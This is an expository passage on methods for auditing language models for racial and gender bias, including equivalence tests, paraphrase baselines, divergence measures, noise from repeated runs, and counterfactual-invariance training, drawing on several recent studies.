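A model may still respond to names even if the measured gap isn't statistically significant. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-oss-120b's gap runs from 0.61 points in favour of Black names to 0.27 in favour of White ones. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tried to establish how small the effect is.

They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. Each domain had 12 basic profiles, and each profile appeared under 40 names, five for each combination of sex and one of four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four. The study took 40,726 requests. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

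To go further, they used an equivalence test. An ordinary test assumes that there is no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test assumes that the effect is at least as large as some margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. The margin is a tolerance for the average difference between groups. For the ratings of job applicants, the test worked like this:

1. Choose the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran used 0.090 rating points, the advantage that an earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found for Black claimants.
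2. Estimate the average difference and its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Profiles with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names, with a standard error of 0.023.
3. Add and subtract 1.645 standard errors to get a 90% interval. This one runs from about 0.01 to 0.084.
4. If the whole interval lies between −0.090 and +0.090, conclude that the average effect is smaller than the margin. Here it does, narrowly.

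For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions, which was the penalty the same benchmark had found for Asian claimants. The table shows where the data met each margin.

| | Margin | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.090 points | met | met | met |
| Rank among four | 0.067 positions | met with extra data | not met | not met |

With the first 150 sets of job applicants, Vohra and Ravikiran could only show that any ranking penalty for Black names was below 0.174 positions. They then added 600 sets, which lowered the limit to 0.052. They decided to add these after seeing the first estimate, which makes the result a little weaker than if they had planned it. The tests could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed in either.

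An effect can be different from zero and still smaller than the margin. In the lending ratings, Black names had an advantage of 0.045 points, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The interval excludes both zero and the margin of 0.090, although the result is not significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. An auditor should report both an ordinary test, which is used to detect a difference from zero, and an equivalence test, which is used to show that any difference is smaller than the margin.

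Neither margin is based on a judgement about harm. A result within both margins shows that the average effect is smaller than an effect previously found in charitable aid, but not that it is harmless. A difference of 0.084 points could still matter to applicants close to a cutoff.

An audit of medical advice has a better basis for its margin. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked 17 models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decide whether to offer opioids. They tested some models under several settings, making 24 configurations in total. For pain ratings they chose a margin of one point, half the change that doctors consider clinically important. All 574 differences between other patients and White men were within this margin. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point.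 Young and Matthews acknowledge that one point is generous, because the clinical figure describes changes within one patient rather than differences between groups.

The opioid results depend on the margin. Of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid, 229 counted as equivalent to zero with a margin of 10 percentage points, but only 170 did with a margin of 5 points. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across the whole study, but that null result is much more informative about pain ratings than about opioids.

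An equivalence test on averages can also miss individual flips. With a margin of one percentage point, GPT-oss-120b would pass because its 95% interval lies well within that margin, even though changing the name reversed one decision in nine. Gemma-4-31B would also pass, although its gap is highly statistically significant.

### What the audit itself adds

The two hiring audits seem to disagree. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by 1.04 points. The later audit included that model among its five, and their combined hiring gap was 0.2 points in the opposite direction, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Combining five models could hide a bias in one of them. The 12 hiring profiles may also have included few borderline candidates, and a small effect of the name cannot change the decision when a model clearly accepts or rejects someone. With 24,024 pairs, the earlier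 audit probably had many more close cases.

Side-by-side comparisons can also produce uninformative ties. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same profile under four names, the models always ranked all four equally. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not show that the models handled race differently from other details. The useful rankings came from sets in which the profiles differed in quality. Each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position, so neither quality nor position could favour one group on average.

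The order of the applicants mattered about as much as their names. Being first in the list improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so either could be larger. An auditor has to balance the order, because always listing the White name first could create a gap unrelated to race.

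Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could detect bias by adding artificial differences to the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 of an added difference of 0.50, but could not reliably distinguish an added 0.10 from zero. An experiment can also show a false bias if names are not balanced across profiles. In one of their side experiments, the schedule accidentally gave Black names to weaker job applications. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points, which fell to 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

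### What a name signals besides race

A name can suggest someone's age, class or country of origin as well as their race. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979 to select names that were much more common in one racial group. They then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and rejected names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not associate with Black people. To check whether employers were responding to class, they compared the callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had given their babies that name, and found little relationship. This is good evidence about employers in 2001 and 2002, but a language model may have learned other associations with the names.

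The effect of a single name can look like a group effect. In a smaller study, Young and Matthews used two names for each group. The model Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of this difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points above his but only 0.010 above those of Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study, the model would have seemed to favour women and minorities in general. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so this explanation is likely but not established.

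Sending more requests does not solve the problem if they reuse the same names. The intervals that Gao and colleagues report account for variation between job advertisements, so they indicate what would happen with other jobs but not with other names. Vohra and Ravikiran removed each of their 40 names in turn, and no main estimate changed by more than 0.02 standard deviations. So no single unusual name caused their result, but all the names for a group could still suggest the same social class.

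The test also depends on the model inferring the intended group from the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created résumés for six racial or ethnic groups, using affiliations and languages as well as names, and asked four models to identify the group. The models were right for at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the White ones, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined. A comparison between "Black" and "White" résumés may therefore actually compare an applicant whose race the model can identify with one whose race it cannot.

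Stating race directly avoids that uncertainty but may produce a different reaction. In the pain study, six differences were significant after correction within a single model. All six occurred when the prompt stated the patient's race, and all favoured Black patients. In contrast, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that six small models gave non-White candidates lower scores when job advertisements used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". An auditor who finds no effect of names has therefore not ruled out an effect of explicit labels.

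### Who gets the interview and who gets the salary

The result can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to decide. In Gao and colleagues' gender test, which concerned interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, although it had no significant racial gap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, with identical résumés under men's and women's names or pronouns. Overall, the models were more likely to hire the women and rated them as better qualified, but most recommended paying them less, so an auditor who asked only about hiring would have missed the bias against women in pay.

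Keita and colleagues also found a pay gap when they asked five models to estimate salaries, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert in human resources. The male versions received average estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher in all ten combinations of model and role. But besides changing the applicant's name, title and pronouns, the researchers used words such as "decisive" in the men's résumés and words such as "empathetic" in the women's.

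To separate these effects, Keita and colleagues rewrote 300 résumés so that men and women appeared with both kinds of description. When four models acted as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of them. When the models acted as a senior expert, only Llama's estimate rose. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role.

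GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in the interview test but estimated salaries $899 higher for the men's résumés when acting as an ordinary recruiter. This resembles the older models' pattern of more interviews for women and more money for men, but GPT-4o-mini's pay gap came mainly from the masculine and feminine descriptions. When the descriptions were the same, the male name, title and pronouns changed its salary estimate by −0.4%, which was not significantly different from zero.

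## Comparing the change with the model's ordinary instability

GPT-oss-120b's reversals after a change of name may reflect general instability rather than race. An auditor can check this with a baseline perturbation, which is an edit that should not affect the output, such as a paraphrase that keeps the name the same.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Compared to What?*, using 919 multiple-choice questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis. They excluded questions where gender matters medically. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they instead paraphrased one sentence. The difference, about seven answers, was not statistically significant.

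Gender may still have made a difference. The p-value of 0.27 implies a 95% interval in which swapping gender flipped between about 2 percentage points fewer answers than paraphrasing and about 3 points more, so gender could account for anywhere from none to about 30 of the changed answers. A 70-billion-parameter version of the model changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference.

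### What else a swap changes

To change a patient's gender in a text, an auditor has to change words such as "male", pronouns or first names. Each of these edits also changes features unrelated to gender, such as how common the text's words are, and a model may react to those features.

Causal inference researchers call the missing assumption "treatment variation irrelevance": every way of carrying out a treatment has the same effect. Yang and colleagues argue that text edits violate this assumption, so the effect of gender on a model has no single value. They use the paraphrase roughly as a drug trial uses a placebo, to measure the effect of editing the text apart from the change in gender.

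The placebo has to be about the same size as the treatment. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a set of medical cases, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could manage at home. When they reworded 60%, it changed 14%. They therefore matched each paraphrase to the swap:

1. Measure what share of the tokens the gender swap changes.
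2. Ask another model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the original text by changing the same share without changing the meaning.
3. Measure the result, report the error to GPT-5.2 and let it try again, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
4. If no attempt comes that close, use the nearest one that does not exceed the target.

In one case, swapping the patient's gender changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense". The method met its target for 196 of 200 gender edits. Yang and colleagues concede that a paraphrase can still change the meaning of a medical case. That would make the baseline too high and make a real effect of gender harder to detect.

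### Jensen-Shannon divergence and the paired test

The flip rate ignores any change that leaves the final answer the same. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, compares the probabilities behind the answers instead. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k) / M(k)]

where each sum runs over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

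Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, so its probability under M is 0.90. The first sum is 0.024 and the second is 0.018, so the JSD, which is their average, is 0.021. The table compares this with two other changes.

| "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Does the answer flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | no | 0.021 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | yes | 0.007 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | yes | 0.71 |

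The flip rate doesn't count the first change and counts the other two equally. The JSD is above zero for all three, and it is larger for a drop of 0.10 near certainty, where the probability of "no" triples, than for the same drop near 0.50.

Yang and colleagues test whether gender matters more than wording by calculating two divergences for each case, one for the swap and one for the paraphrase, and subtracting the second from the first. If the swap gives 0.021 and the paraphrase 0.005, the difference is 0.016. They average these differences over all cases and divide the average by the standard error. Pairing helps because some cases are so close that any edit can change the output, and the subtraction removes much of that variation.

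In simulations with effects of known size, the JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. The difference was largest for a question that the model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, where few answers could flip. But the JSD requires the model's probabilities, which auditors cannot get for models such as Claude. It also doesn't show the direction of a change, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 and a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 give the same value.

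### Earlier audits with a baseline added

The MedPerturb dataset contains 100 medical cases, and its creators reported that changes to gender and writing style influenced language models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama models, four kinds of edit, three questions about care and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only five tests showed a significantly larger change than the paraphrase produced, and none of them involved a gender edit. All five came from the smaller model, after an edit that added exclamations and words such as "really".

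The method can detect a large effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. But 100 cases are too few to rule out a small effect of gender on care.

Their analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, is less convincing. Across 70 scenarios, changing a White man to a Black man raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Neither this change nor the 13 other demographic changes differed significantly from a paraphrase, but the five measures do not record whom a change favours. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest, while the change of race raises them by 1 every time. The two effects are about equally large,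 but only the change of race consistently favours one group.

A test of direction can also mislead if paraphrasing alone shifts the model's outputs in a consistent direction. The Q-Pain dataset has 50 cases about pain treatment, and an earlier study had used it to find racial disparities in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues repeated the 28 comparisons between groups and found five significant differences. In three of them, the model refused treatment to Asian men more often. In four of the five, a matching paraphrase also shifted the refusal probability significantly. This casts doubt on the role of race but doesn't rule it out, because the effect of changing race could still differ from the effect of paraphrasing.

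They then estimated the effect of race on GPT-2's log-odds of giving treatment, using two baselines: paraphrasing the case and adding an irrelevant sentence to it.

| Patient's race changed from White to | Effect relative to added sentence | Effect relative to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | −0.087 | −0.004 |
| Black | +0.034 | +0.117 |

The effect on Asian patients was significant when compared with the added sentence but not with the paraphrase. But switching baselines raised the estimates for Asian and Black patients by the same 0.083, leaving the gap between them at 0.121. This suggests that the two harmless edits themselves had different effects on treatment.

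Yang and colleagues largely avoided this problem with Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies. They swapped the subject's gender in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession. Equal numbers of swaps went in each direction, so any general effect of the baseline cancelled out. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a 50% chance to 38%. Few biographies had probabilities that close to 50%, so the larger model flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. The effect was still statistically significant, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰.

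### Choosing the noise to compare with

An auditor can also measure instability by rerunning an identical prompt. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate varied by decision, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

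Bellibatlu and colleagues also show why a flip rate can hide a real effect. If a model says yes to one version of an application with probability p and to the other with probability q, a single run of each gives different answers with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

Half the term in square brackets is the average rate at which each version disagrees with itself. The attribute adds only the square of its effect. Suppose the loan applicant's scores of 0.70 as a man and 0.64 as a woman were a language model's chances of saying yes. A swap would change the answer 44.4% of the time, compared with 44.0% from noise alone. An auditor who measured noise only on the woman's version would get 46.1%, so the swap would seem to cause fewer flips than noise alone.

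Young and Matthews write that an auditor cannot attribute a flip rate below this noise to the demographic change. They are right, but such a flip rate is not evidence of fairness either. The directional gap is more informative. When both versions have the same chances, noise between runs is equally likely to favour either one, so it cannot explain a consistent preference for one group's names.

Comparing the change in a model's output with the variation between repeated runs is usually a weaker check than comparing it with the change a paraphrase causes. In the MedPerturb experiment, the change exceeded the noise between runs for 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but for 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two checks use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

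The measured instability also depends on how the text is paraphrased. *Lost in Translation* (2026) measured how much rewording changed models' preference for stereotyped text. The typical change was 0.005 when a language model rewrote the text, and between 0.019 and 0.030 when a machine translated the same 92 items into another language and back. An auditor who set a tolerance from these figures could make it four to six times looser by choosing translation instead of rewriting.

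### A tolerance from repeated runs

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used repeated runs to set an explicit tolerance. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of sex and four racial or ethnic groups, and each model summarised every version twice. The first three sentences of a summary had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant suited the job.

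The facts changed little with the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed a lot. Nghiem and colleagues scored that sentence from 0 to 1 for "agency", or how much it portrayed the applicant as taking initiative. When one chief executive's résumé had a Black man's name, Llama mentioned "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", which scored 0.90. When the same résumé had an Asian woman's name, Llama described an ability to direct staff and work with the board, which scored 0.08.

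For each model, they measured how much the agency score differed between two runs with the same name and set the tolerance at the 95th percentile of these differences, so about 5% of repeated runs exceed it by design. They then calculated the share of name changes that shifted the score by more than the tolerance and divided it by the share for repeated runs. A ratio of 1 means that changing the name caused large differences no more often than running the model again.

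The highest ratio for any pair of groups was 1.93 for Gemma, 1.76 for Llama, 1.51 for Qwen and 1.06 for GPT-4o-mini. Gemma's ratio came from comparing Asian men's names with White women's, where 9.6% of changes exceeded the tolerance. Large changes went in both directions about equally often, so no group had a consistent advantage.

These ratios do not separate the effect of race from general sensitivity to wording, because the baseline changes no text. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the demographic contrast matters because names from the same racial group produced fewer large differences than names from different groups. But their same-race names shared a surname, so changing race replaced two words and changing sex replaced only one. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a longer edit causes more change by itself.

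### Flips that favour nobody

Nghiem and colleagues then asked GPT-4o-mini and Gemma to act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10, with 6 as the passing score. If k of the eight versions of a résumé pass, k(8 − k) of the 28 pairs get opposite decisions. For example, if six pass, the flip rate is 12/28, or 43%. The table gives the average flip rate over 5,000 sets of eight, using summaries written by Gemma.

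| What the judge read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé with the name | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence of the summary only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When GPT-4o-mini read the résumés, average scores ranged from 5.50 for White men to 5.66 for Black and Hispanic women. When it read only the fourth sentence, the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank to 0.04 points, but the flip rate rose. An auditor who compared only group averages would prefer the second setup, even though it makes an applicant's result less predictable.

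The flip rates include ordinary noise, because Nghiem and colleagues did not subtract the rate at which two summaries under the same name would lead to opposite decisions. That noise may explain much of the result. In cases where changing the name shifted the agency or subjectivity of the fourth sentence beyond the tolerance, two runs under the same name also differed by more than the tolerance 72% to 88% of the time, compared with about 20% across all cases. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that changing the name mostly amplifies existing instability.

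Some of the overlap arises because both comparisons use the same summaries. A single odd summary can put a case in both groups, since it differs from its repeat and from the summaries under other names. Employers can still use the finding without knowing anyone's race or sex, by running each résumé twice under the applicant's real name and sending unstable cases to a person.

### What individual fairness requires of an unstable model

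Yang and colleagues see no reason to call a model especially sensitive to gender if swapping gender changes no more answers than paraphrasing does. Nghiem and colleagues object to instability even when it favours no group, because the same applicant can get a different score under a different name, which they see as a violation of counterfactual fairness.

Yang and colleagues ask what the model responds to, and they say explicitly that their method does not judge whether a response is appropriate. Nghiem and colleagues ask whether an applicant would have got the same result under another name. The table shows how the answers to these two questions can differ for one résumé and three imaginary models.

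| Model | Chance of interview for Emily | For Lakisha | For Emily, résumé reworded | Name matters more than wording? | Individually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | no | yes |
| Reacts to any edit | 100% | 0% | 0% | no | no |
| Reacts to the name | 100% | 0% | 100% | yes | no |

A model that decides by tossing a coin changes its decision in half of all swaps between Emily and Lakisha, but it treats them alike. Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues defined it, compares the probabilities of each outcome, which are identical for both names. An auditor testing for individual fairness should therefore allow for noise between runs.

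A model that reacts to any edit is still unfair if it always rejects Lakisha and always accepts Emily, whose application is identical except for the name. Rewording a sentence could also have lost Emily the interview, but Lakisha is still treated worse than an identical applicant. The effect of the paraphrase does weaken the case that race explains the rejection, so the evidence that the model violates individual fairness is stronger than the evidence that it discriminates by race.

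### Is an arbitrary decision a wrong in itself?

Nghiem and colleagues support their position by citing Creel and Hellman (2022) on the harm of arbitrary exclusion, but *The Algorithmic Leviathan* argues that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", Creel and Hellman apply the word to decisions made with a tool that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A rejected borrower who complained about such a decision would be claiming that the lender has a duty to her to pursue its profits efficiently, and they see no such duty.

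They give the same answer to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. If a company looking for the best widget makers selects Jane and rejects Joe, who is equally skilled, it has used a poor tool but has not wronged Joe. This directly challenges individual fairness. They make exceptions, such as when an employer has promised to use certain criteria. Rejecting someone because of race is also wrong, but because race is a bad reason rather than an arbitrary one.

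On this view, Yang and colleagues' question matters morally. Lakisha is wronged if a model rejects her because her name suggests she is Black. But if the model rejects her because any small edit would have changed its decision, a single employer who uses it may have done nothing wrong.

This conclusion changes when many employers use the same algorithm, because it can shut the same person out of much of the job market. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. One of their remedies is to add some randomness to the algorithm. By this reasoning, a model whose decisions vary between runs is less worrying than one that is stable but sensitive to wording. An applicant rejected by the varying model may succeed with the next employer that uses it, but the stable model will reject the same application for the same job every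 time.

### A noisier model gets a looser tolerance

If the tolerance is based on a model's own noise, a less stable model can change its output more before it fails. The table shows this for Nghiem and colleagues' agency scores. For each model, the last two columns describe the pair of groups with the highest ratio.

| Model | Tolerance | Average change, same name | Average change, different names | Ratio |
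|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.17 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 1.93 |
| Llama | 0.23 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 1.76 |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.054 | 0.077 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.33 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 1.06 |

GPT-4o-mini has the best ratio, although its scores moved most when the name changed. A difference of 0.25 between two applicants would exceed the tolerance for Gemma but not for GPT-4o-mini. The ratio shows that changing the name has little effect on GPT-4o-mini's scores beyond their usual noise, but chance still affects an applicant's summary more with GPT-4o-mini than with Gemma.

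Similarly, on the medical questions, the larger version of DeepSeek-R1 changed about 68 answers after the gender swap and significantly exceeded its baseline, while the smaller one changed about 137 and did not. In the MedPerturb experiment, swapping gender produced almost the same divergence in both Llama models on the question of managing at home (0.0201 and 0.0192). That divergence was significant relative to the noise between runs only for the larger model, which had less than half as much noise as the smaller one.

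Developers can also change the noise through a model's settings. Bellibatlu and colleagues cut the noise in their main model by 39% by taking the majority answer from five runs, and three of the four models they ran locally became consistent across repeated runs at temperature 0. A developer could instead raise the temperature, which would loosen the tolerance without making the model fairer. An auditor can prevent this by also setting a limit on the noise. A hospital has good reason to reject a model that changes 14% of its diagnoses after a paraphrase, whether or not gender also affects them.

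## Open-ended answers, where some dependence is right

When an auditor changes a patient's sex, a diagnosis chosen from a list either changes or stays the same. But people mostly ask language models for free text, and a model's two paragraphs of advice will almost never match word for word. Some differences don't matter. A woman told to rest her ankle and call her doctor tomorrow gets the same advice as a man told to stay off his ankle and ring his doctor in the morning.

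Other differences are necessary. A 30-year-old woman who asks which cancer screenings she needs should hear about cervical screening, and a man of the same age should not. A test that counts every change as discrimination would wrongly flag this difference.

### Questions that need different answers

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to distinguish between groups. One of their examples is the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. Suppose a man and a woman each ask a model whether the draft applies to them. If the model answers yes to the man and no to the woman, both answers are right, but a swap test records a flip. A model that gives them the same answer passes the test but misinforms one of them.

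"Fairness through Difference Awareness" tests whether models treat groups differently when they should. It covers ten models and 16,000 questions from eight scenarios, and finds that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at this. It also separates benchmarks into descriptive ones, which depend on facts, normative ones, which depend on values, and ones about associations. An auditor can check the law to see whether the US military draft applies only to men, but would find it harder to check the paper's suggestion that calling a girl a terrorist may do less harm than calling a Muslim person one.

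In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). They gave each pair one of three labels for how relevant that attribute is to the question. The last column shows the number of pairs based on HealthBench, a collection of health questions.

| Label | Example | What the two answers should do | All pairs | Health pairs |
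|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Cooking instructions | Give the same advice in the same tone | 1,737 | 881 |
| Dependent | Notable female or male filmmakers | Differ where the attribute matters | 379 | 87 |
| Agnostic | Advice before a blind date | Either is acceptable | 466 | 176 |

A model that answered every pair correctly would change its answer in at least 379 of them. A rule that allowed no sensitivity to protected attributes would therefore count 14.7% of pairs as discrimination, or 32.7% if the model also tailored its answers to the agnostic pairs.

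These labels partly specify the distance in the Lipschitz condition. An invariant label sets the distance between the two people to 0, and a dependent label makes it greater than 0 without specifying how much greater. Demir and colleagues concede that there is no single definition of how a dependent answer should change.

### The same behaviour in different words

For invariant pairs, Demir and colleagues compare what the answers do rather than their words. Let Y be an answer, and let H(Y) stand for its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. A model is invariant if, for every behaviour h,

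p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

where x and x′ are the two prompts. Suppose a model recommends an X-ray for the same sprained ankle in 80% of its answers to men and 60% of its answers to women. It fails, however similar the wording. Like Dwork and colleagues' condition, the definition compares probabilities, but it puts no number on "≈", so it has no explicit tolerance. Although Demir and colleagues start from counterfactual fairness, they change only the words that name the group, as in a plain swap.

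Two of their examples show why differences in wording are a poor guide to unequal treatment. One trained model described the job of a male and a female "change management executive", and another suggested Disneyland rides for a boy and a girl. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the words of the two answers was nearly equal for the two pairs (0.26 and 0.27). But language models acting as judges scored the first pair 27 out of 100 for equal treatment and the second 72. In the first pair, the man's role included managing risk and performance, while the woman's included championing inclusion, and the answer about her credited women with stronger empathy.

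Nobody has a general formula for H, so Demir and colleagues use a reward model instead. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers to a prompt people will prefer. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, the predicted chance that people prefer a to b is

1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)])

Scores of 5 and 3 give an 88% chance that the first answer is preferred, and so do scores of 15 and 13. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score under one prompt would not change the predictions. Scores from two different prompts are therefore not comparable. If a model's answers average 5 for women and 15 for men, the gap may come entirely from the prompts.

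Demir and colleagues found such an effect in a reward model called Skywork. They had it score identical answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender. The scores averaged about 0.24 higher when the prompt named a White person or a man. The answer scored higher with the White prompt in 69% of the race comparisons and with the male prompt in 74% of the gender comparisons.

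Their correction is to score both sets of answers under the same prompt:

1. Take the answers the model wrote for the man and swap the gendered words, so that "he can call his doctor" becomes "she can call her doctor".
2. Score the rewritten answers under the woman's prompt.
3. Score the answers the model wrote for the woman under that prompt too, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Do the same in the other direction under the man's prompt.

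Suppose a woman and a man get the same advice, which scores 5 under her prompt and 7 under his. Scoring each answer under its own prompt gives a false gap of 2. Scoring both under the woman's prompt gives 5 for each, so there is no gap.

The rewriting follows fixed rules, which are fast but crude. They leave names unchanged and alter words about other people, so a father's advice to his son becomes a mother's advice to her daughter. A bigger limitation is that two different answers can get the same score. If women received advice to rest an injured knee and men received advice to exercise it, and the reward model scored both answers 5, the comparison would show no gap. Finding no gap is therefore only weak evidence of equal treatment, although a gap under one prompt is evidence of unequal treatment.

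### How ordinary training widened the gaps

To see how training affects these gaps, Demir and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. They then used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers that score above their average more likely.

GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so a bonus for White or male prompts affects training only if it differs between answers, as it did here. Answers written for a White person scored 0.33 higher under the White prompt than under the Black one, while answers written for a Black person scored 0.15 higher. Demir and colleagues treat half the difference, about 0.09, as the reward for fitting the answer to the group. The equivalent reward for gender was about 0.15. Training can therefore teach a model to write differently for each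 group even where the group is irrelevant.

After 1,000 training steps, the answers scored higher for general quality but lower on all four of the judges' criteria: equal substance, equal assumptions about ability, equal tone, and no unprompted remarks about race or gender. One prompt asked how to help a grandmother find a Medicare plan. The answer for a White grandmother gave general guidance, while the answer for a Black grandmother called for "culturally competent" support and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". The judges gave this pair 47 out of 100.

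Demir and colleagues then added a penalty for gaps in average score under the same prompt. A model trained this way scored 95 on the Medicare question. It scored 92 on a question about how male or female chefs train, compared with 61 after ordinary training. These are selected examples, but the judges also gave the penalised model the highest overall score.

The penalty did not remove the gaps. Across the four groups, answers written for a group still scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher under that group's prompt than rewritten answers from the opposite group. By the formula above, gaps of that size correspond to a predicted 60% to 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Before reinforcement learning, the two sets of scores had been almost identical, but the model was unhelpful. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods slowed the growth of bias without preventing it.

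Multiple-choice tests missed much of this. Ordinary training appeared to reduce bias on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about stereotypes, even as the open-ended answers got worse. Another method, which penalised differences in next-word probabilities, did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on free text, where its paired answers began alike and then diverged.

In a second experiment, Demir and colleagues also trained on dependent pairs, without applying the penalty to them. They suggest that the model learned when group differences matter. The judges' scores support this, but the results on a subset of Wang and colleagues' difference-awareness questions are less encouraging. Of those 1,819 questions, 698 require equal treatment and 1,121 require a distinction, so a model that always chose equal treatment would get 38% right. Ordinary training lowered accuracy on the equal-treatment questions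 and raised it on the others. The penalised model kept its early accuracy on the equal-treatment questions but did worse than the ordinary model on those requiring a distinction. A general change in how readily the models distinguish groups could produce this pattern without either model learning when to do so. On DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions, the penalised model ended with as large a gap as the ordinary one.

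### OpenAI's test for harmful stereotypes

OpenAI took a different approach in 2024, when it studied what it called first-person fairness, meaning fairness to the person using a chatbot. The study covered 66 tasks, six models, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*. It relied mainly on English conversations and common US names.

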